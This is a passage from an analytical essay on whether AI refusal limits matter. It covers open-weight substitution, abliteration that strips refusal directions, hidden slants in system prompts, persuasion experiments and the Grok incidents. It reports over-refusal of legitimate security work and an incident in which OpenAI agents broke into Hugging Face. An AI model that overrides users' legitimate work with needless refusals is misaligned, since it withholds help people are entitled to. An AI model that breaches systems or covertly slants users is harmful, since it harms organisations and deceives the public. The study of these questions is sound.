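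The same algebra can show how the value of a limit changes over time if q is allowed to vary. Using the invented shares from the first row of the table, suppose the best open model is only a fifth as useful for the harmful purpose on the day a closed model gains some new ability. Then q is 0.2, and the remaining harm is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Once open models have caught up completely, q is 1 and the remaining harm is 0.7. The limit therefore prevents much more harm in the first few months, and after that it still stops the people who give up. Because new closed models keep adding abilities, this early period starts again for each new ability.

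ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* reports that the average wait for an abliterated version of a new open model, one with its guardrails removed, fell from more than 24 days in 2024 to less than three. Nearly all the delay before a new capability is available without guardrails now comes from the time open models take to catch up with closed ones.

Six months is useful only if somebody uses the time, and for biological weapons there are obvious things to do. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, recommends much better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, strong safeguards on closed models, and leaving dangerous virology data out of the training of open-weight models. The post concedes that terrorists could train the knowledge back in, but guesses that the added friction might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. It expects open-weight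 models that can help make biological weapons to cause many deaths, but still advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against their release, because open models also help safety research.

### Does delay help with ideological content?

The argument from delay holds only for tasks that older models can't do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Klempner (2026) argues that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation, since anyone can want to cause harm but planning an attack takes expertise. Limits on technical help restrict access to that expertise. Ideological content mostly affects motivation, and open models have for years been able to write a competent speech praising an armed movement.

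People writing extremist material often don't need an altered model. The Anti-Defamation League tested 17 open-weight models in September 2025, and Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025) reports that none of them refused a prompt built on an old antisemitic trope about finance. They produced Holocaust denial in only about 14% of cases, so their ordinary refusals did hold back some of the worst material. People who want that material too can use models with their refusals removed. According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, a self-described Nazi gave one such model a persona and sold it as a chatbot for $14.88, a number with symbolic meaning among neo-Nazis. His customers didn't have to alter or install anything.

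Users who are refused can also switch to another closed model. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never agreed to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every such request without a jailbreak. So in February 2026, a user whom ChatGPT refused could get what she wanted from Gemini, a comparable closed model. But she would still have been using a company's servers, where someone might notice a pattern in her requests.

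For a single piece of propaganda, then, q is about 1 from the first day, so delay doesn't help. It might help against a campaign. If newer models turn out to be much better at tailoring messages to thousands of voters, withholding that ability for six months could prevent its use until after an election. Outside elections, it is less clear how anyone would use the extra time, since there is no equivalent of DNA screening for persuasive arguments.

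When q is 1, the harm prevented shrinks to d, the share of people who give up. A professional propagandist won't give up, and an idle user who does might never have found an audience for the speech anyway. The case for friction is stronger where the harm falls partly on the person asking. Hadley puts most weight on people who radicalise themselves, for whom a chatbot that takes the project seriously and answers every doubt may matter more than any one text. A lonely teenager who drifts into such a conversation in an ordinary app hasn't set out to find a model with its refusals removed. He uses what is already on his phone, much as people in a crisis use the tablets already in the house, so the paracetamol evidence fits this case best.

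## The case that limits matter because most people use the default

Most people who use a chatbot are not trying to misuse it. The algebra in the previous section excludes them, because it starts with people whom a model has refused. But a developer's choices affect them too, through the model's default behavior. On this view, refusals and careful political defaults are worth having even if anyone can remove them from a downloaded copy, because hardly anyone will.

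### Accidental and intentional harms

The idea appears in the same 2023 essay that states the weak substitution argument most clearly. Narayanan and colleagues distinguish accidental harms, which happen to users who never sought them, from intentional harms, which a user works to bring about. Their claim that alignment is pointless against adversaries with a small budget applies only to intentional harms.

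They are much more positive about post-training as a way to prevent accidents. GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, could already write a homework essay, but even an innocent prompt like "Two Muslims walked into a" could make it produce an offensive stereotype. Meta released Galactica a couple of weeks before ChatGPT came out and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. The essay credits post-training with largely solving this problem. People can still jailbreak ChatGPT, but nobody does so by accident, so the essay argues that a developer can disclaim some of the responsibility for what the jailbroken model produces.

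Someone who strips the refusals from Llama on a laptop changes nothing for a person using ChatGPT on a phone. Refusals that anyone can remove can therefore still protect the people who never try to remove them. A small exception is that some applications 10a Labs found on GitHub use an uncensored model by default, and their users may not know it.

The essay also discusses casual adversaries, such as a teenager who bullies a classmate with dozens of messages that seem to come from different people. The teenager intends harm but won't put much work into it. "Regular people use products, not technologies", the essay says, and they have neither the time nor the expertise to install an open model and tinker with it. This part of the argument is weaker now because an uncensored model can be a product too. A registry supplies ready-to-run models, and at least one seller has offered an extremist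 chatbot that customers could use without installing anything. The point about accidents doesn't depend on how hard such models are to get.

How reliable a default needs to be depends on how much harm its failures do. Narayanan and colleagues compare a chatbot's refusals to content moderation on social media, where a single failure usually does little damage. They make an exception for assistants that can access personal data, because an attacker might hijack one with a malicious email. The comparison with moderation seems right for political answers, since one slanted summary does little harm and the worry is the same slant repeated in millions of them.

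### What a model can't see

*AI safety is not a model property* explains why refusals are much less effective against people with bad intentions. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to avoid ever writing a phishing email. Disinformation poses the same problem, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of news stories and add the misleading context himself.

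The model also doesn't know who is asking for the rally speech against the immigration bill, or why. The user might be a campaigner, a student preparing for a debate, or a supporter of the bill who wants to know the opposing arguments. If the model guesses, it will refuse some harmless users and help some harmful ones. The essay therefore recommends putting the main defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email scanners or in a company's review of a whole account, where analysts can examine hundreds of requests instead of one.

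A default needs much less context, because a model can give a balanced account of the bill without knowing why the user wants it. The essay says its argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias and toxicity, as one would expect if those problems mostly affect people with no hidden purpose.

For political views, the case for defaults holds only if most people keep the default and the default has some effect on what they think.

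### Do people keep the default?

In other fields, people often keep the default. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-out group, who got an option unless they declined it, with an opt-in group, who had to ask for it. On average, uptake was 0.68 standard deviations higher in the opt-out groups. For yes-or-no choices, it was about 27 percentage points higher.

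The results vary widely around that average. Of the 58, 46 were clearly positive, ten were not statistically significant, and two were negative. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller ones on environmental choices. They also worked better when people took the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. People could easily take a chatbot's usual way of answering as both.

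In a well-known experiment on organ donation, described in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. So making donation the default added almost nothing, while the opposite default kept many people from donating who would otherwise have chosen to. If political answers work similarly, then for users who would have asked for even-handed answers anyway, an even-handed default changes little and a slanted one changes a lot. In the paper's own four experiments, defaults had a large advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer, and many questions to chatbots are quick ones.

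These studies are only a rough guide to chatbots. Many chatbot users probably don't know they could ask for a different slant, whereas a person filling in a donor form can see the box, so chatbot users should be even less likely to change the default. OpenAI and its competitors could count how many people write custom instructions or choose a political perspective, but no such figure seems to be public.

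The closest evidence comes from experiments on how people talk to chatbots. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans ask a chatbot about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to leave. About 81% of the opening messages asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants sought the model's opinion. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern for better-known issues, with two-thirds of the messages in their experiment requesting information. Most of these people were using the chatbot as a search engine and accepting whatever slant its answers had, although paid survey respondents may behave differently from people at home.

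The default also varies somewhat between users. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes tests in which ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions held information about invented users without stating their politics outright. ChatGPT's answers still tended to follow the views of Republican or Democratic voters, depending on that information. OpenAI's current written policy is that memory should not override objectivity. If the behaviour persists anyway, users can get a slanted default without choosing it or knowing about it.

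### Does a default change anyone's mind?

Chatbots lean somewhat politically by default. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) reports that when researchers there gave several widely used models a Danish newspaper's election quiz, all of them placed at the centre or to its left. But a lean on a quiz may not affect users, and only experiments on people can show whether it does.

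*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of an ordinary default. In the study, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account, some read what GPT-4o wrote by default, and others read versions that the researchers had told GPT-4o to slant. All the accounts were factually accurate. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

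| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.11 |

(The differences come from unrounded averages.) The default version moved readers about half as far as the deliberately liberal one. The paper describes this as a shift from a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one, which overstates a change of a tenth of a point. Daniel Karell, one of the authors, calls the difference slight in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*. The result is also fragile, because the default version had no significant effect on liberal, moderate or conservative readers when the researchers looked at each group separately. Wikipedia also has its own point of view, so the experiment compares two sources and doesn't measure distance from neutrality.

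Aldahoul and colleagues found a larger effect, but with models they had picked for their extreme positions. They asked 1,500 Americans about four policies each and, on randomly selected questions, gave them a chatbot whose measured position on that topic was far from the centre. Respondents didn't know its position. When they had the chatbot, they were 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as it did, with a plausible range of about 2 to 8 points. The effect was largest on policing (8 points) and immigration (7), and it was no smaller for people who followed politics closely. The researchers consider it comparable to or larger than the effect of campaign advertising.

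However, the comparison group had no chatbot. People with a chatbot had to spend at least three minutes on the question, while the others typically took about 16 seconds. Some of the 5 points may therefore come from new information that any competent chatbot would have supplied in that time, rather than from the slant.

The experiment by Fisher and colleagues avoids this problem because its comparison group also talked to a chatbot, one with no added slant. The other two groups used chatbots with hidden liberal or conservative instructions. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal one raised education by 5.0 and cut public safety by 6.6. People who noticed the bias were influenced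 about as much as those who didn't. The sample was small, the model (GPT-3.5) is old, and participants had nothing at stake in an imaginary budget, but of these experiments, this one provides the clearest evidence that a hidden slant can move people who don't share it.

Some evidence also suggests that current defaults do little harm and perhaps some good. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans either discussed policy proposals with one of six models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, or chatted about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On average, these changes went in the same direction as those in earlier deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss the issues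 in groups. If such a poll is a good standard, the models were mostly informing people. Unlike the polls, the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

The same experiment also complicates the argument that defaults matter. The six models' effects did not differ significantly overall, although the models came from companies with different attitudes to politics. If all the mainstream defaults affect users alike, it hardly matters how careful any one developer is. But the researchers tested for differences topic by topic, with only about 43 people for each combination of model and topic, so they could easily have missed moderate ones. Also, as far as anyone knows, none of the six companies had set out to slant its model on these topics.

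If a company did set out to persuade, the effect would be considerably larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told 19 models to argue for a given position in conversations with 76,977 people in the UK. The best-known models moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept 36% to 42% of the original effect, or about 4 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, so an ordinary update could unintentionally make a model noticeably more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

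Models have improved since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tests AI against elite debaters, including four world champions, and finds the AI more persuasive.

Warning people that a chatbot is politically biased makes it somewhat less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which such a warning cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%.

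These experiments suggest that an ordinary default has a small effect on opinions and a deliberate slant has a moderate one. The default could still matter in total because so many people encounter it. But the studies all covered only one or two sittings, and nobody has shown whether small effects add up over years of use, fade between conversations, or cancel out because the same model leans different ways on different issues.

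### Grok in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI has shown several times how quickly a change to a default can spread. Anyone on X, Musk's social network, can ask its chatbot Grok a question by tagging it in a conversation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the version on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

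xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it broke the company's own policies. The person responsible had got around the review that prompt changes normally go through, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, and xAI promised further checks. It had given the same explanation for biased political answers in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). After the May incident it also published Grok's system prompts.

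In July, xAI changed Grok's instructions to permit "politically incorrect" claims, and Grok began posting racist and antisemitic material and calling itself "MechaHitler". The company removed the directive on 8 July. In *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. He said the changes seemed to have encouraged the bot to reproduce toxic content.

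These incidents are evidence of how many people a prompt change can reach, but nobody measured whether any reader changed their mind. The baseball fans presumably noticed that something was wrong. A subtler instruction in the same prompt would have reached the same people and might have lasted much longer. Central control also let xAI correct Grok for everyone within hours, whereas the maker of an altered open-weight model can't correct the copies on other people's computers.

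Grok also shows that developers don't have precise control over a default. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* describes a newspaper's test in which Grok leaned further right than the other chatbots but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, a chatbot that the company Gab markets around Christian and conservative values, often gave left-leaning answers too.

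### A billion users and 13 million downloads

OpenAI had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. For altered models, the nearest figure is Weidmann's claim of 13 million downloads in total for those made with his tool. The first number is about 90 times the second, but they measure different things:

- OpenAI's figure counts users in one week, while the downloads have accumulated since the tool came out.
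- One person can account for many downloads.
- One download can also serve many people, if somebody builds an app or a paid service on it.
- The download figure covers one tool, and leaves out models that people altered by other methods.
- Most of ChatGPT's users probably never ask it about politics in a given week, and people may use an altered model precisely for what ChatGPT refuses.

The first two points make 13 million an overestimate of the audience for altered models, and the next two make it an underestimate. Even if the true audience were ten times that, it would be about a ninth of OpenAI's, without counting other companies' closed assistants. So the closed defaults almost certainly reach far more people than altered models do.

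An example with invented percentages shows why the difference in audience size matters. Suppose that 1% of OpenAI's weekly users, or 12 million people, discuss some policy with ChatGPT, and that a slant in its default persuades 5% of them, or 600,000 people, to adopt its position. Now suppose that each of the 13 million downloads is a separate person, that 1% of them discuss the same policy with an altered model, and that it is twice as persuasive. It would persuade 13,000 people. The comparison shows much less about deliberate misuse, because a single competent propagandist can reach a large audience with one download.

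### The user who asks for a view

The main objection to this argument is that it supports careful defaults, not limits on range. The user who asks for a one-sided speech against the immigration bill has already left the default and knows the speech is one-sided. A developer could give her any view she requests and keep an even-handed default for everyone else, without losing any protection against accidents. The two essays on alignment and safety support this objection, since the first argues that refusals are useful mainly for preventing accidents and the second doubts that a model can tell good requests from bad ones.

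One reply is that the person who asks often isn't the person who reads the result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Unlike a user who asks for herself, these voters didn't ask for a slant, and they may not know that they are talking to a machine. But that difference doesn't justify limiting what views a model will express, since a human speechwriter may write a one-sided speech without wronging the voters who hear it. Covert operations are objectionable because of their deception, and perhaps their scale, and a rule against those can apply equally to every political view. Hackenburg and colleagues also found conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to be 41% and 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, so a bot that argues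 privately with thousands of voters deserves more concern than a speech. But whoever runs such a bot is an intentional adversary and can use an open-weight model, so a limit here has to work by adding friction.

A better reply concerns products whose users didn't choose the setting. A company that builds an app on a closed model writes the app's standing instructions, which its customers rarely see. If the company instructs a voter-information app to favour one party, the slant works as a default for the voter, who didn't ask for it. Fisher and colleagues tested something close to this, and in their experiment the hidden slant influenced people of both parties.

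People are also bad at noticing when a chatbot is being used to promote someone else's interests. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment in which researchers instructed a chatbot to promote certain products. Only about 18% of participants both noticed a bias and identified what the chatbot was promoting, and the figure fell to 9.5% when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent. Most participants stuck with their choices even after learning what had happened. The results may differ for politics, where people have firmer views.

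So there is a good case for limiting what a business may have a model argue to customers who don't know it is doing so. Requiring disclosure would be milder and would still allow openly partisan products, such as a debating site that argues one side to users who know what they signed up for. But the experiment with warnings suggests that disclosure would remove only part of the effect, and Fisher and colleagues found that noticing the bias didn't help much. A business determined to hide its slant could also switch to an open-weight model, but it would have to run the model itself or find a host. A dishonest campaign might do that, though a careless app developer probably wouldn't.

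The July incident at xAI suggests another reply, that a developer may not be able to widen the range without changing the default. The new instruction permitted certain claims, and Grok began making them to people who hadn't asked. Anthropic's view that narrow training often has broad effects supports this concern. But one badly worded prompt on one chatbot is weak evidence, and many models already write one-sided speeches on request while giving balanced summaries by default. The risk is a reason to test the default after each change to the limits, and perhaps to widen them gradually.

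None of these replies covers a user who asks a general-purpose chatbot for the strongest case for an unpopular view and reads it alone. She chose the slant, so she knows about it. A developer may have other grounds for refusing, for instance if she asks for praise of the armed movement and seems to be talking herself into joining it. But the argument from defaults gives no reason to refuse her and some reason not to, because if she moves to an altered model and stays there, she loses the closed model's careful defaults on every other question she asks.

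## The case that narrow limits are the problem

Some critics think people often switch to models nobody moderates because closed models' narrow limits fail them on legitimate requests. These critics argue that developers would do less harm by offering a wider ideological range themselves. Researchers have measured how often models refuse legitimate requests in at least one field, but they know much less about where the refused users go.

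### A model for every group

In *Uncensored Models* (2023), Hartford explains why he publishes models without refusals. Many open models at the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers, so they picked up its refusals and, in his view, its American and progressive outlook. He objects that America's culture isn't the only one and that no single set of values is correct. He argues that Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other interest group "deserve their model".

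Hartford calls his solution composable alignment. Someone first makes a model that follows instructions but has no built-in refusals, and each group then adds the values it wants. But even the starting model has an outlook from its earlier training, which is the proposal's weak point. Hartford says he removes biased answers as well as refusals, and one reader asked in the comments how he could recognise bias without adding his own.

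He also gives two reasons that have little to do with politics. The first is that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with murderers in it, erotic role-play, or satisfying curiosity about dangerous things. The second is that a program on his own computer should do what he wants, as his toaster and car do.

Hartford concedes, though, that it is "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist controversial and dangerous questions, and he thinks OpenAI's alignment is pretty good for general purposes. So he supports a cautious public service for most people and open models for those it doesn't suit, and isn't really asking OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

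This is a case against narrow closed models only if most people won't use the alternative. Even if every group has its own model, most of its members will probably still use ChatGPT or a competitor, and a model they would have to find and install does little for them. A closed service can offer something close to what Hartford wants through custom instructions or products that openly take a side. OpenAI's rule that its models should present views from any point on the spectrum provides much of this.

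### When closed models refuse the defenders

The best evidence that limits fail legitimate users comes from computer security, where defenders and attackers use much the same language. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests to three AI models. All were legitimate, because they came from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional hackers.

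| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o (closed) | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| With words such as "exploit" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| About making a system's settings more secure | 43.8% |
| About analysing malware | 34.3% |
| About analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When a language model reworded the first group to leave the claim out, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. In the pilot terrorism benchmark, posing as a researcher made models refuse less often. The two studies used different models and questions, but neither result suggests that models can use such claims to tell honest users from dishonest ones.

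All three models date from 2024, so current ones may do better or worse. The program that detected refusals also overcounted them. In a check of 200 responses, it labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%, so Campbell and colleagues treat the refusal rates they report as upper bounds.

When most users are harmless, even a modest error rate means refusing many legitimate requests. Suppose attackers send 1% of 10,000 security requests, and a model refuses 80% of theirs and 12% of everyone else's. (All of these figures except the 12% are invented.) The model then refuses 80 malicious requests and 1,188 legitimate ones, or about 15 legitimate for each malicious one.

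The complaint got much more attention in July 2026, when leading closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff's requests contained real attack commands and that the providers' guardrails blocked them. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

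Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, took this as a case for open models. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) writes that a closed model carried out the attack, guardrails kept other closed models from helping the defence, and an open model not "hobbled by excessive guardrails" did help. He also accuses closed developers of lobbying to hamstring their open competitors.

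Hugging Face confirms his account of the refusals in its statement but draws a narrower lesson. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, and adds that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its co-founder Clement Delangue went further on X. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes him as saying that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions".

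The attack is poor evidence against guardrails, because OpenAI had loosened them. OpenAI (2026) explains that the attacking models had reduced cyber refusals for a test and ran without the filters the company uses in its products. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out that the two sides of the incident had opposite problems with guardrails. Hugging Face doesn't mention removing any refusals from GLM-5.2. An ordinary open-weight model was apparently enough, so the incident doesn't show that defenders need uncensored ones.

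After the attack, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives vetted defenders more access to its models' cyber capabilities. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, told CNA that American labs should move towards this kind of controlled access instead of simply removing their guardrails. But the access can come too late, as it did for Hugging Face, and a smaller company might not realise that it needs vetting until during a break-in.

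### Wide on views, strict on dangerous help

Vetting users is a poor remedy for limits on political views. A security company can show who it is and why it needs help, but it would be strange to make someone prove her identity before ChatGPT writes her a speech against an immigration bill.

A developer can instead allow a wide range of views while staying strict about dangerous help. Ng seems to accept a similar distinction, since he thinks models should refuse detailed directions for hurting people and requests for clearly criminal acts. Hartford's essay doesn't make this distinction when it claims that Republicans deserve their own model and defends people who are curious about bombs. A developer can agree with him about Republicans, which is a question of values, and still refuse to share dangerous knowledge about bombs.

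The two partly overlap. A speech praising the armed movement expresses a view, but it could also help the movement recruit. A historian, a novelist or someone training content moderators might want the speech for a good reason, much as Hugging Face had a good reason to submit attack commands. Nothing comparable to the student competition seems to show how often closed models refuse such people.

### Limits as tools for censors

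Narrow limits might also be dangerous because of who controls them later. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that the methods developers use to prevent harmful answers work equally well for censorship, because the methods don't determine what counts as harmful. Someone who controls a model's development can filter its pretraining text so it never learns about an event, or choose post-training examples that favour one ideology. Whoever runs the finished model can rewrite its system prompt. Filtering the pretraining text is the most expensive of these and has the deepest effect, while rewriting the system prompt costs almost nothing and leaves the model's knowledge intact.

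People who see narrow limits as the problem rely mainly on evidence from China, where the internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline. About half of these concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They also cite Grok as a case of an owner using a system prompt to promote his own politics.

China is a weak test of whether better alignment methods lead to more censorship, because its government already censored other media. It can also ban foreign models, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. The worry may apply better to countries where censoring a chatbot would be new. If a company has a reliable system for declining political requests, a government or a new owner only has to add topics to it, and users may not notice.

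Still, the argument supports outside checks more than wide limits. A company with a very permissive policy has the same methods and could tighten the policy overnight. Ball and Hackemann therefore recommend independent audits, better tests for suppressed information, and enough competing models that users have a real choice. They don't want alignment research to stop, partly because criminals could more easily use models without safeguards.

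Open-weight models add to that choice. Others could make R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 with much of the political censorship trained out, only because DeepSeek had published the weights. Open weights protect choice less if open models fall far behind closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of a "digital feudalism" in which everyone has to rent capable AI from a few companies. With an open model, people can look for hidden slants, adapt it to their own purposes and keep their data private.

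The same essay counts over 338,000 derivatives of the Mistral, Llama and Qwen models. About six months later, 10a Labs found roughly 12,200 uncensored repositories, including copies and merges. The two counts used different methods, but removing refusals seems to be a small part of what people do with open models.

The essay opposes restrictions on open models unless there is confident evidence of serious risk. In August 2025 it called the advantage that the best models gave bad actors "negligible". That judgment is harder to defend now that OpenAI's models have exploited a previously unknown flaw and broken into another company. The essay also concedes that closed access and filters measurably lower risk. It objects to rules that hold back open releases, so a closed developer could agree with all of it and still keep its own limits.

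Ball and Hackemann also set out a libertarian view, which they don't adopt, that adults should be able to get whatever content they ask for. People can write radical pamphlets in Microsoft Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to check them. A developer can reply that a chatbot, unlike Word, composes the pamphlet, and that the company has to answer for what its service produces. Hartford grants part of this when he writes that alignment gives a company political, legal and PR protection.

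A company can be responsible for its own product's words even if the same words are available elsewhere, so the substitution argument doesn't defeat this reason for a limit. But this reason matters mostly to the company. If ChatGPT refuses to write a user's political satire, the user gains nothing from OpenAI's good reputation. And a company that mainly wants to avoid embarrassment will probably be strictest about unpopular opinions, where critics of narrow limits most want a wide range.

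### Do refusals drive people away?

People dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Normal answers won 36% of the time (users can also declare a tie), refusals that cited a lack of ability or information won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Users were more forgiving when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal. But users could choose the other answer without any effort because it was already on the screen, so their votes don't show that refusals make people switch chatbots.

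Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, come closer to measuring whether users switch models. They used data from the same site, by then called LMArena, to estimate how users decide whether to make a risky request and which model they prefer for it. Closed models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but their stricter refusals let weaker open models compete for risky requests. Closed models might gain share if every model had to follow the same policy. These estimates come from choices on a comparison site, where switching is free, and cover open models in general, not uncensored ones specifically.

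LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* quotes a malware analyst who tried Kimi K3, an open model. He said it behaved as he had expected Claude Opus to behave by 2026 and made his team wonder why they pay Anthropic. CNA reports that GLM-5.2 has climbed OpenRouter's usage charts, but it also nearly rivals the leading American models at a lower cost, which would attract customers even if no model had refused them.

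All of this concerns ordinary open models. The evidence that refusals drive people to uncensored ones is only anecdotal. NPR's report, as carried by WYSU (2026), also calls the evidence on how people use altered models anecdotal. One of its examples points the other way. A user on a cybercrime forum who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked for ways around a model's guardrails rather than for a model without any. There seems to be no public survey or usage data tracking whether people switch to uncensored models after a refusal.

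Developers could partly fill this gap. OpenAI, for example, could check whether people use ChatGPT less in the month after their first refusal than similar people who made similar requests and got an answer. That would show whether refusals make people leave, though not where they go. Another test would be whether downloads of altered models rise soon after a closed model's policy is suddenly tightened.

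Even if refusals drive people away, wider limits might not bring them back. Hartford wants a program that obeys him on his own computer, and no change of policy at OpenAI would give him that. For Hugging Face, a second benefit of GLM-5.2 was that no attacker data or credentials left its systems. Someone who writes erotica or is exploring an unpopular ideology may also prefer a model that no company can monitor, however permissive the company is. Wider limits seem more likely to keep people who haven't left yet, such as a novelist who has run into a couple of refusals and might still pay for a service that hosts uncensored models.

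## Does removing refusals restore the full range of political views?

The response a user gets to a contested political question depends on whether the model will answer, what stance it takes, and what it knows. Removing refusals targets only the first of these. Yet people on both sides of this argument tend to assume that a model without refusals will say anything. The substitution argument, that a user whom ChatGPT refuses will get the same speech from an open copy, depends on this assumption. Hartford relies on something similar when he offers a model without refusals as a base to which every group can add its own values. The assumption seems fairly safe for dangerous instructions, because a model that knows the answer and no longer refuses will usually give it, but it needs testing for political views.

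### Refusal and stance as directions

A model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Abliteration edits out one direction in that space. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, credits Arditi and colleagues (2024) with the finding behind the method, that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. Suppressing activity along this direction stops a model from refusing, and adding activity makes it refuse. Other researchers have since disputed that one direction accounts for every refusal.

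A toy example shows why removing refusals might leave a model's political views unchanged. Suppose the model's internal state consists of only two numbers. The first measures how strongly the state pushes towards refusal, and the second measures the model's stance on some question, negative for one side and positive for the other. A model in the state (3, −2) will probably refuse, but if it did answer, it would take the negative side.

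Suppose the direction the edit removes is pure refusal, (1, 0). The edit sets the first number to zero, so the state becomes (0, −2). The model now answers and takes the same side it would have taken before.

Now suppose the direction is a mixture, (0.8, 0.6). The amount of the state that lies along it is 3 × 0.8 + (−2) × 0.6 = 1.2, and the edit subtracts that much of the direction:

(3, −2) − 1.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.04, −2.72)

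As a side effect, the edit has made the stance more extreme. It has also left much of the refusal in place, because it missed the pure refusal direction. The same edit would move a model that started at (3, 2) to (0.12, −0.16), removing nearly all of both the refusal and the stance. An imprecise edit can therefore strengthen or weaken a political slant, depending on where the model started.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so an edit to the refusal direction should leave political stance mostly unchanged. But refusal and stance may be related. If a developer used the same round of training to teach a model to refuse some political questions and answer others with official slogans, the two behaviours could share a direction. Ko also gives a practical reason to expect little change in stance. People estimate the refusal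 direction from harmful and harmless requests and check the edit on the same kind of requests, so neither step involves political stance.

### Two pairs of models and the status of Taiwan

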